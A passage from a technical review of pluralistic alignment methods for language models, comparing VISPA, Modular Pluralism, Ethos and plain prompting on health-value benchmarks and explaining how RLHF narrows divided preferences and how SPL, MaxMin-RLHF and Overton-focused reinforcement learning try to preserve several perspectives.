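The headings also suggest that the aggregator adds a lot of its own material. Social contract theory is not in the value pool. Another printed answer, about removing a tumour, uses the standard principles of medical ethics as headings (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), but only justice is in the pool.

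One of the printed questions for distributional mode is about a veterinarian treating an animal with an incurable disease and severe pain. The options are to discuss humane options with the owner or to let the animal suffer. All six comments support the first option, for different reasons such as compassion, honesty with the owner and a duty of care. The average therefore strongly favours it, as it should in a clear-cut case. Such an average can match a divided population only if the comments disagree or leave the aggregator uncertain.

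### What the aggregator loses

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues measured how much of the drafts reaches the final answer. They counted a draft as covered if it entailed at least one sentence of the answer. On average, 51.2% of drafts were covered, and 33.8% of the sentences in the answers didn't follow from any draft. Drafts from the models trained on social media were covered more often (57.7%) than those from the models trained on news (44.7%). They found no significant bias against left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning drafts.

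On health questions, Shetty and colleagues found that the six comments in Modular Pluralism together expressed 47.84% of the reference values. The final answers covered only 15% to 25%, depending on the aggregator, which is at most about half of what the comments covered. Some of this loss may come from the scoring, because the NLI model may miss arguments when a summary packs several into one sentence. But Shetty and colleagues also found that the aggregator favours comments according to their position in the prompt.

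Adding more drafts can't stop the aggregator from leaving views out. Shetty and colleagues replaced the community models with role-playing agents chosen by GPT-4o, and increasing the number of agents from six to ten raised the coverage of the drafts from 44.16% to 49.37%, but the aggregator would still have had to keep the additional views. A developer should therefore measure coverage separately for the drafts and the final answer, and shuffle the order of the drafts to see whether the same ones are still left out.

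### The competing methods

Zheng and colleagues compare VISPA with four alternatives, which differ mainly in where the drafts come from.

**Modular Pluralism** gets its drafts from language models fine-tuned on text from different communities. VISPA combines its comments in much the same way, but the distributional modes differ. Modular Pluralism gives each community a weight $w_i$, such as the share of voters registered with each party, and computes

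$$p(o\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,p(o\mid x,m_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Suppose three comments lead the aggregator to put 90%, 60% and 20% on "abstaining from vaccination is unacceptable". With equal weights, the average is 56.7%. If the comments come from communities that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, the weighted average is 67%. VISPA has no obvious counterpart to these population weights, because people don't divide into those who value benevolence and those who value security. Its equal weights are convenient but have no basis in the population. A developer with survey data could fit weights on some questions and test them on others.

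Modular Pluralism also lets a developer add a model for a community that the system represents poorly. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on texts about Asian culture, the JS distance for Japan and India fell by an average of 5.2%. Adding a model for African culture reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya.

**Ethos**, described in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), uses personas instead of extra models and has two stages. In the first, a structured prompt generates personas for the situation. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role as a stakeholder, and the prompt calls for these attributes to differ as much as possible between personas. One persona is the "Public Health Steward", who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and speaks for public health systems. In the second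 stage, the model writes a perspective for each persona.

Ethos doesn't need fine-tuning or access to activations, and it isn't limited to a fixed pool of values. But a prompt that pushes for variety can produce views that nobody holds. In the answer about the tumour, a "biosecurity pragmatist" worries about preventing "genetic contagion", although tumours aren't normally contagious.

**Routing** sends the question to a single community model and gives only its comment to the aggregator. The papers call this a mixture of experts. The **unmodified model** answers the question without drafts or instructions about pluralism.

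### Plain prompting on health questions

Feng and colleagues also tested plain prompting, which adds an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. Modular Pluralism did better on their general datasets. They found that prompting often led to rigid answers that set one side against the other and then drew a conclusion.

Shetty and colleagues got the opposite result on VITAL's health questions. They tested eight models that had gone through ordinary alignment, and with all eight, plain prompting covered more of the reference values than Modular Pluralism. The gap was largest with Gemma-7B, where prompting covered 40.61% and Modular Pluralism 22.18%. Even the unmodified models beat Modular Pluralism in every case except LLaMA3-8B. Human judges also preferred the prompted answers to Modular Pluralism's.

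The community models probably explain part of the reversal. They were trained on political news and social media, and much of what matters in a medical decision isn't political. But replacing them with models trained on texts about different cultures helped only slightly, raising LLaMA2-7B's coverage from 15.15% to 17.61%. Using a version of LLaMA2-7B specialised in mental health as the aggregator lowered coverage to 12.00%. Modular Pluralism's answers were also shorter, which is a disadvantage under the coverage score. With ChatGPT as the aggregator, they averaged 5.2 sentences, compared with 11.6 for prompting.

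Anyone building a pluralistic system should therefore include plain prompting as a baseline, which Zheng and colleagues did not do. Plain prompting takes almost no effort and works with every model.

### Overton coverage

The table shows value coverage on VITAL, with LLaMA3-8B as VISPA's steered model. The prompting column comes from Shetty and colleagues, and the averages are calculated from the rows.

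| Aggregator | Unmodified | Prompting | Routing | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.76 | 22.88 | 19.58 | 15.38 | 23.11 | **35.86** |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.35 | 33.04 | 20.20 | 14.82 | 22.32 | **35.27** |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.93 | 27.41 | 24.70 | 24.51 | 25.44 | **30.71** |
| Gemma-7B | 38.60 | 40.61 | 26.00 | 22.18 | 30.17 | **43.76** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.41 | 34.42 | 28.14 | 22.30 | **44.27** | 36.50 |
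| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.29 | 29.43 | 25.21 | 25.09 | **42.73** | 37.93 |
| ChatGPT | 26.70 | 32.22 | 18.84 | 18.06 | 21.14 | **34.85** |
| Average | 26.9 | 31.4 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 36.4 |

VISPA scores highest with five of the seven aggregators, and Ethos scores highest with both Qwen2.5 models. On average, VISPA scores 9.5 points above the unmodified models but only 5.0 points above prompting. Prompting also beats Ethos on average. With five of the seven aggregators, VISPA's advantage over prompting is less than 3.5 points, a small gain for a method that uses 31 value vectors and six drafts per question.

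Ethos may do well on the Qwen2.5 models because it relies on the model's own knowledge to write the perspectives, whereas VISPA's drafts come from LLaMA3-8B whichever model combines them. Ethos's low score with ChatGPT doesn't fit this explanation, though. VISPA's projection variant narrowly beats Ethos on both Qwen2.5 models, scoring 44.50% and 42.83%, but its comments are more often gibberish.

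The comparison is also weaker because the methods may have been scored with different NLI models. Zheng and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers. Shetty and colleagues scored VITAL's answers with an NLI model by Schuster and colleagues. The VISPA paper lists a Microsoft model for scoring Overton answers, although the text of its first version cites Schuster's. The same Modular Pluralism system once scored 29% with one NLI model and 55% with another, so a mismatch here could change the scores by more than VISPA's lead.

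The first version raises another doubt because it gives separate confidence intervals for an "average score" and for "value coverage". For four of six aggregators, the headline coverage figure lies inside the interval for the average score, while the intervals for value coverage are all above 99%. The headline figures may therefore be average entailment scores rather than the share of values covered. Scoring every method's answers with the same program would settle both doubts. Until then, the ranking of VISPA against the copied baselines is provisional.

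### When a draft makes a capable model worse

In steerable mode, the unmodified model often wins. These are the accuracies on VITAL's Value Kaleidoscope items, where the model decides whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could go either way:

| Aggregator | Unmodified | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA | VISPA minus unmodified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.80 | 35.07 | 39.60 | 41.53 | +21.7 |
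| LLaMA2-7B | 34.33 | 34.92 | 38.42 | 49.57 | +15.2 |
| ChatGPT | 65.60 | 47.00 | 48.02 | 68.70 | +3.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 48.54 | 42.03 | 37.75 | 50.22 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.68 | 49.87 | 57.66 | 58.58 | −8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.11 | 58.22 | 48.33 | 63.89 | −8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.50 | – | – | 63.12 | −9.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 67.71 | 41.78 | 50.34 | 52.63 | −15.1 |

VISPA helps the models that do badly on their own and harms most of those that do well, with ChatGPT as an exception. Some of the largest gains come from fixing a basic failure. On the general version of this task, Feng and colleagues found that LLaMA2-13B had an accuracy of 21.0% and a balanced accuracy of 33.0%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy over the three possible answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33.3%. LLaMA2-13B was probably giving the same answer nearly every time, and almost any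 relevant comment could make its answers vary.

The losses are easier to understand with a simple model. Suppose the aggregator answers correctly with probability $p$ when it works alone, the comment points to the correct answer with probability $q$, and the aggregator follows the comment a fraction $f$ of the time, whether or not the comment is right. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=f\,q+(1-f)\,p.$$

With $p=0.725$, as for Gemma-3-12B, and invented values of $q=0.54$ and $f=0.5$, the accuracy is 63%, close to VISPA's result. Under these assumptions, a comment helps only if it is right more often than the aggregator. An aggregator that followed comments mainly when its own answer was uncertain could still benefit from less accurate comments, but models tend to rely on a passage that the prompt presents as a reference.

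A weaker draft writer can't fully explain the losses, because the largest is for LLaMA3-8B, which is also the model that VISPA steers. It answers correctly 67.71% of the time by itself and 52.63% after reading its own steered comment. Steering may damage its reasoning, as it did in Jin and colleagues' tests on factual questions. Even the best of six comments may fit the requested value poorly, or it may argue for one side when the right answer is that the value could go either way. Modular Pluralism and Ethos don't use steering but also lower LLaMA3-8B's accuracy, so part of the loss seems to come from giving the model a comment it didn't need.

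The wording of the request for a comment also matters. Zheng and colleagues steered towards the ten Schwartz values and compared a request to choose between "support", "oppose" and "either" with a request for an open comment on how the value applies. The open wording raised accuracy from 48.70% to 61.70% with Qwen2.5-14B as the aggregator and from 38.00% to 50.10% with Gemma-7B. They think the multiple-choice wording makes the steered model commit to an answer early and then justify it weakly. These gains are larger than many of the gaps between methods, and the other methods in the table may not have had equally well-chosen prompts.

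OpinionQA items add another difficulty because they ask how a demographic group would answer, and VISPA has to represent that group with a comment on a single value. For example, it might use tradition to represent older people, which would be a stereotype even if it improved the score.

For a capable aggregator in steerable mode, the sensible default is to name the requested value in the prompt and leave out the draft. A developer who still wants to use drafts should run the aggregator with and without them on a set of test questions and count how often a draft turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Steering a stronger open model might also help, but Zheng and colleagues steered only LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

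### Matching how populations divide

VISPA's results are better in distributional mode. These are the average JS distances on VITAL over the seven original aggregators, where lower is better:

| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | MoralChoice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 0.369 | 0.302 |
| Routing | 0.456 | 0.331 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.318 | 0.218 |
| Ethos | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| VISPA | 0.254 | 0.202 |

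VISPA improves on the unmodified model with every aggregator on both datasets, but it beats the other methods less consistently. On GlobalOpinionQA, Ethos has a lower distance than VISPA with four of the seven aggregators (both Qwen2.5 models, LLaMA2-13B and ChatGPT). On MoralChoice, VISPA beats Modular Pluralism with five aggregators, matches it with Gemma-7B and trails it by 0.004 with Qwen2.5-7B.

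Some of the improvement probably comes from averaging itself. After ordinary alignment, models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, and averaging several distributions that disagree produces a flatter one. Shetty and colleagues measured the flattening with entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain and $\ln 4\approx1.39$ when it divides its probability equally among four options. Modular Pluralism raised the average entropy from 0.32 to 1.06 with ChatGPT as the aggregator, and from 0.33 to 1.20 with Gemma-7B.

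A flatter distribution can score well without containing any information about the population. Suppose people divide 60/40 on a question. With natural logarithms, a model that answers 99/1 has a JS distance of 0.378, while one that always answers 50/50 has a distance of 0.071. On MoralChoice, the 50/50 model would have a distance of 0 for the ambiguous scenarios and 0.4645 for the clear ones. If half of VITAL's scenarios are ambiguous, its average would be 0.232, which is better than Ethos and not far behind VISPA. Zheng and colleagues don't include this baseline. It would be easy to compute and would show how much the value comments contribute beyond making the aggregator less certain.

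### Results outside health, and changes between versions

Zheng and colleagues also tested VISPA on samples from the four general datasets, with LLaMA2-13B as the aggregator. In the first version of the paper, VISPA and Ethos are nearly level on coverage (30.34% and 30.03%) and steerable accuracy (37.34% and 37.70%). VISPA has the lowest JS distance, at 0.23, compared with 0.38 for Ethos and 0.56 for Modular Pluralism.

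Zheng and colleagues' figures for Modular Pluralism are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Feng and colleagues reported JS distances of 0.22 and 0.29 for the same aggregator on the two distributional datasets. They also reported steerable accuracies of 52.2% and 50.8%, compared with 34.47% in Zheng and colleagues' results. The samples differ, but that alone is unlikely to double the JS distance. Against the original figures, VISPA would be roughly level with Modular Pluralism on JS distance and well behind it on steerable accuracy.

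Readers who have the first version should also know that several VITAL figures changed:

- The tables comparing steering variants had the labels for the projection and probe variants the wrong way round, so VISPA's default results appeared under "projection-based".
- The main table gave ChatGPT's Overton coverage as 39.06%, while an appendix gave 34.85%. The lower figure, which the table above uses, fits the averages in the revised paper.
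- The average steerable accuracy over six aggregators was 52.6%, level with the unmodified models. In the revised paper it is 51.1%, slightly below them.
- The first version had no results for Gemma-3-12B, one of the models that VISPA makes worse in steerable mode.

Most of these corrections make VISPA look slightly weaker. They don't change which method leads in Overton mode, but mixing figures from both versions could easily lead to a wrong conclusion about the steering variants.

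### What human judges preferred

For 100 VITAL scenarios, two volunteers compared VISPA's Overton answer with another method's answer, without knowing which was which. They chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values or called it a tie:

| Compared with | VISPA wins (%) | Tie (%) | VISPA loses (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modular Pluralism | 65 | 1 | 34 |
| Ethos | 55 | 30 | 15 |

These results don't depend on an NLI model, so they provide separate support for VISPA in Overton mode. If the percentages correspond to 100 independent comparisons, sampling error alone can't explain either lead. VISPA won 66% of the comparisons with Modular Pluralism that didn't end in a tie, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 75%.

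The volunteers often disagreed. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.427, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the proportions in the Ethos row, that kappa would mean they gave the same verdict on about two thirds of the scenarios. In the first version of the paper, two of its authors were the annotators, and their kappa was 0.471. Using volunteers removes an obvious source of bias, but two people still can't represent the range of views that an Overton answer is meant to include.

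VISPA's win over Modular Pluralism on health questions is a modest achievement, since plain prompting had already beaten Modular Pluralism in VITAL's human comparison. The win over Ethos is more informative, but the question may have led volunteers to favor answers that look pluralistic. The VISPA answers printed in the paper have a bold heading for each ethical principle, even when every section has the same conclusion, as in the mask example. A better test would be to recruit people who disagree about a question and ask each whether the answer states their view fairly.

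## Training a model to give several perspectives

VISPA needs several drafts and an aggregator because a model tends to give only one view by default. A developer could instead train a single model to give several perspectives without steering. This is difficult because ordinary preference training narrows a model's answers even when the people who rate them disagree.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

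Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to a question and 40% prefer answer B. RLHF first fits a reward model, which gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, the formula Kim and colleagues used to compare two texts, in which the odds that a rater prefers A are $e^{r_A-r_B}$. To reproduce the 60%, the gap between the scores has to be $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. At this stage the scores still reflect the disagreement, because a larger majority would have produced a larger gap.

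The next step loses it. RLHF trains the language model $\pi$ to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each time the model gives B instead of A, it loses 0.405 in reward. Without the penalty it would do best by always giving A, and the same would be true if the raters had split 51/49. With the penalty, the best model is

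$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds of A after training are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With a penalty strength of $\beta=1$, the odds are 1.5, so the model gives A 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}=57.7$, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this result for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. A $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the 10th power, and a $\beta$ of 0.01 raises them to the 100th, which turns a 51/49 split into 98/2.

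The starting model matters too. This table gives the share of A after training when 60% of raters prefer it:

| Share of A in the starting model | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% | ~100% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% | ~100% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% | ~100% |

A weak penalty exaggerates the majority, while a strong one preserves the starting model's bias. In the first row, that bias means the answer most people prefer appears only 14% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) focus on the starting model's bias in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If the starting model gives an answer almost no probability, training can't bring that answer back, even with a perfect reward model. They call the extreme case preference collapse. The formula describes a model that has fully optimised its objective. Developers often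 stop earlier, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided starting models are by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing the probabilities the model gave them. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one response has 50 more tokens than the other, and each extra token has a probability of about 0.5, the longer response is about $2^{50}$ times less probable, even if both argue for the same view. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a viewpoint. A direct test would group responses by the view they express and add up the probabilities in each group.

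### Training the model to match the raters

Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The best model is now $\pi(y)=e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$. This is the reward model's own split, so the example gives 60/40 whatever the starting model preferred.

But the starting model also keeps the text readable. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over them. With OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

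They then measured how far the trained model's relative preference between two responses diverged from the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B, this divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, or about 30%. With a different scaling of the rewards, it fell only from 1.53 to 1.33, or 13%. The better match also had drawbacks. In the first comparison, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, meaning the text was less varied, which is odd for a method designed to preserve disagreement. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the probability threshold concentrates the model on the responses above it.

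Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model in the objective but separate two effects that $\beta$ normally controls together. The KL penalty is the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which keeps the model close to its starting point, minus the entropy $H(\pi)$, which keeps its output varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each its own strength:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

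When $\alpha=\beta$, this is standard RLHF. In general, the best model gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of A in the example from 98% to 88%, and $\alpha=1$ lowers it to 60%. The starting model has little influence at $\alpha=1$, where one that gives A 90% of the time raises A's share only from 60% to 65%.

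A developer can train SPL on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers as DPO, by changing one term in the loss:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)\right],$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one.

A simpler way to get variety is to train with DPO and then raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with this approach on Mistral-7B, generating 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, and SPL gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model named the doctor Amelia in both printed examples. At a temperature of 1.4 the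 names varied, but one story turned into fragments of computer code. SPL produced different characters and plots in readable sentences.

Quality still falls as $\alpha$ rises, and the best results came from values well below the $\alpha=1$ needed in theory for proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues think noise may be one reason. Raters of the dataset they used disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that could be carelessness or indifference. A model that reproduces this disagreement also reproduces the mistakes, which a majority vote would have removed. The best amount of narrowing therefore depends on why people disagree, which can't be determined from a dataset with one rating per pair. Collecting several ratings of the same pair, and recording who gave each, would at least show whether the disagreement follows a pattern.

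Some narrowing also helps when a question has a correct answer. On easy and medium mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best. SPL did better only on hard problems with many attempts, where trying different approaches helps. On the hard part of a school mathematics test, it solved 10% more than DPO when each had 128 attempts.

Both methods serve distributional mode only in a limited sense, because their target is raters' preferences between two texts, which can differ from the raters' opinions. Someone who would refuse a vaccine may still prefer the clearer of two answers, even if it recommends vaccination. The experiments described above measure variety, agreement with a reward model and accuracy, so a developer would need to compare a model's answers with survey responses from a population before claiming that the model matches it.

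A model can match a population's overall opinions perfectly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall 50/50 split right.

### MaxMin-RLHF: optimising for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, make the groups part of the training objective. They start from the observation that a single reward model learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences,

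$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_u\eta(u)\,p_u(y_1\succ y_2),$$

where $\eta(u)$ is the share of the feedback that comes from group $u$. They prove that the gap between the model this produces and the best model for a particular group has a lower bound proportional to $\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))$. Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. If a group's share of the feedback falls from 50% to 10%, the bound rises by 80%.

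Training a model with a single reward can fail a minority even when its preferences don't conflict with the majority's, as an experiment with film reviews showed. Most of the feedback favoured positive text regardless of length, while a minority favoured concise text regardless of tone. A review can be both positive and concise, but the trained model wrote very positive text without keeping it concise.

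MaxMin-RLHF has two steps:

1. It learns several reward models from the feedback with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which group each piece of feedback comes from and refitting each group's reward model. The developer doesn't have to label the groups.
2. It trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

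In an invented case, 70% of people give answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and the other 30% do the opposite. A third answer, which explains both views, gets 0.6 from everyone. If we ignore the penalty, training on the average reward favors A, which averages 0.7. Max-min training favors the answer with both views, because its lowest reward from either group is 0.6. Without that third answer, the best max-min model would give A and B equally often, even if the minority were 1% of the population.

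The method ignores the size of the groups, so it doesn't suit distributional mode. It comes closer to Overton mode, but only if the groups like answers that include other people's views. If they don't, the model may learn to give bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

Max-min training also has to compare rewards between groups, and preference data don't fix a common scale. In the Bradley-Terry model only differences between scores matter, so adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged. In the example, its rewards for A, B and the third answer would become 1, 2 and 1.6. The majority's reward would then never exceed the minority's, and the max-min solution would be to give A every time. A developer therefore needs a defensible way to put the groups' rewards on the same scale before using the method. The clustering can also fail by merging a small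 group into a larger one before the second step can protect it.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that MaxMin-RLHF outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, which are now old models. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a post-processing method for mixing different preferences, relates MaxMin-RLHF to multi-objective RLHF, in which the developer chooses a weight for each reward and trains on the weighted sum. Max-min training in effect shifts the weights towards the groups that do worst. Explicit weights are easier to inspect, but someone has to justify them. With weights of 70/30, the model in the example would again produce A.

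A developer who wants steerable mode can keep the group reward models separate and train one language model for each. This avoids comparing rewards between groups, but each model still averages over disagreements within its group.

### Overton pluralistic reinforcement learning

None of these methods directly rewards an answer for including several views. Overton mode has received less attention in general. Wu and Bodhwani could match a study to a mode and a human reference population in 38 cases, and only four of those were for Overton mode. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (February 2026), Fu, Son and Bogunovic use a method they call OP-GRPO to train small models to cover a list of reference perspectives in a single response.

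The references come from ValuePrism, the collection of values, rights and duties that GPT-4 wrote for Kaleido. Many entries overlap because a single idea can appear as a right, a duty and a value. For a question about theft, for example, the right to property and the duty not to steal make nearly the same point. If the reward counted these separately, the model would learn to repeat itself, so Fu and colleagues cleaned the data in three stages:

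1. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, flagged pairs of perspectives whose cosine similarity was above 0.65.
2. Qwen3-14B judged each flagged pair three times. If it called them equivalent at least twice, the researchers deleted one. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, this model's judgements were right 90.5% of the time.
3. The researchers discarded situations with only one or two perspectives left. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote enough new ones to reach five, and people reviewed and lightly edited them.

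This left 30,781 situations, and the share without any redundancy rose from 48.0% to 90.8%. A drawback of requiring at least five perspectives is that some questions may have only three reasonable ones, and the model then learns from the dataset to find two more.

### Matching generated perspectives to references

During training, a program has to identify which reference perspectives an answer covers. For this, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on 15,328 triplets, each containing a perspective, another with the same meaning and one with a different meaning. This fine-tuning moves texts with the same meaning closer together than texts with different meanings.

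High similarity isn't enough by itself, since several sentences may match the same reference. The program therefore masks words that come from the question and matches the texts one to one. It accepts a pair if each is the other's best match and their similarity is at least 0.70, removes both from the pool, and repeats. Here are invented similarities for an answer about abstaining from vaccination:

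| Generated perspective | Health | Autonomy | Duty to others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccination protects a person's own health | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| People may decide what enters their body | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Patients may refuse any treatment | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Without the one-to-one rule, the program would match all three perspectives, two of them with autonomy. Instead, it matches the second perspective with autonomy and the first with health. That leaves the duty to others for the third, but their similarity of 0.38 is too low for a match, so coverage is 2/3.

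In a test with paraphrased perspectives, the complete matcher got every match right in 94.4% of items. The untuned embedding model scored 90.9% with one-to-one matching and 72.8% without it. Qwen3-8B, the best of the language models tested as judges, scored 81.6% and took about 16 times as long. But a paraphrase test is weak evidence of how well the matcher separates opposing stances. "Patients may refuse treatment" and "Patients may not refuse treatment" share most of their words, and embedding models often place such sentences close together. A developer should test the matcher on pairs like this before using it as a reward.

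### Coverage, distinctness and format

Each response has two parts, a list of perspectives and a summary in ordinary prose. The program scores the list and adds three rewards:

| Coverage of references | Reward | Distinct share of the list | Reward |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 60% or less | 0 |
| above 0, below 20% | 0.3 | above 60%, up to 80% | 0.1 |
| 20% to below 40% | 0.6 | above 80%, below 100% | 0.2 |
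| 40% to below 60% | 0.9 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 60% to below 80% | 1.2 | | |
| 80% or more | 1.5 | | |

Correct format adds at most 0.2, and near-duplicate lines reduce that amount. The vaccination answer earns 1.2 for coverage. If the program groups the answer's two perspectives on choice together, only two of the three perspectives are distinct, and the answer earns another 0.1 for distinctness. Replacing the repeated perspective with one about the duty to others would raise the coverage score to 1.5 and the distinctness score to 0.3.

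Before using these rewards, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 16,000 responses that Qwen3-14B had written from the references, to teach it the format. They then trained it on 12,000 situations with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes several responses, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

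If four responses receive rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0, their scores are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, while a KL penalty again keeps the model near its starting point.

### Large gains on familiar references, smaller ones elsewhere

Fu and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One evaluation used 2,000 situations from the cleaned dataset and measured the average probability, according to an NLI model, that an answer contained the reference perspectives. The other used OP-Bench, a set of 60 questions with human-written opinions grouped into clusters, and measured the share of clusters that a judge model considered well represented. The "prompted" models, unlike the trained ones, were explicitly told to discuss several perspectives.

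| Model | NLI score, prompted | NLI score, trained | OP-Bench, prompted | OP-Bench, trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | – | 0.389 | – |

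On the NLI score, every trained model beats much larger prompted ones. For example, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scores 37% higher in relative terms than GPT-OSS-20B and 19% higher than Modular Pluralism, which here used Qwen3-14B to combine its drafts. The gains are smaller on OP-Bench, where training raises Qwen2.5-3B's score by only 10%, compared with 72% on NLI, and GPT-5.4 with a prompt beats all the trained models.

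Much of the NLI gain probably comes from learning what ValuePrism's lists look like. The trained models' data contained thousands of answers built from values, rights and duties, and the test references have the same form. The prompt for the other models suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which would produce many sentences with no counterpart in the references. A fairer baseline prompt would ask for the values, rights and duties at stake and include a few examples. OP-Bench is more informative because its opinions come from people, although Fu and colleagues changed its judging instructions. The original judge estimates whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view, while the modified version requires only one clear matching perspective. This change suits Overton mode, but it means the scores can't be compared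 with other published results.

The choice of NLI model affects the results here as well. With a different NLI model and ten reference perspectives per situation, Modular Pluralism scored 26.0, slightly above the trained Qwen2.5-3B (25.8) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (24.0). The trained models still beat their own prompted versions with every NLI model tested, and they also did so in Chinese.

### How the reward can go wrong

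Rewarding coverage alone encourages long lists, since every extra perspective is another chance to match a reference. When Fu and colleagues removed the distinctness reward, Qwen2.5-3B's responses kept growing after the first 20 training steps. With the reward, their length stabilised. The longer responses didn't improve the test results. For situations with five references, the NLI score was 53.9 without the distinctness reward and 54.6 with it. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage, however, lowered the score to 43.7.

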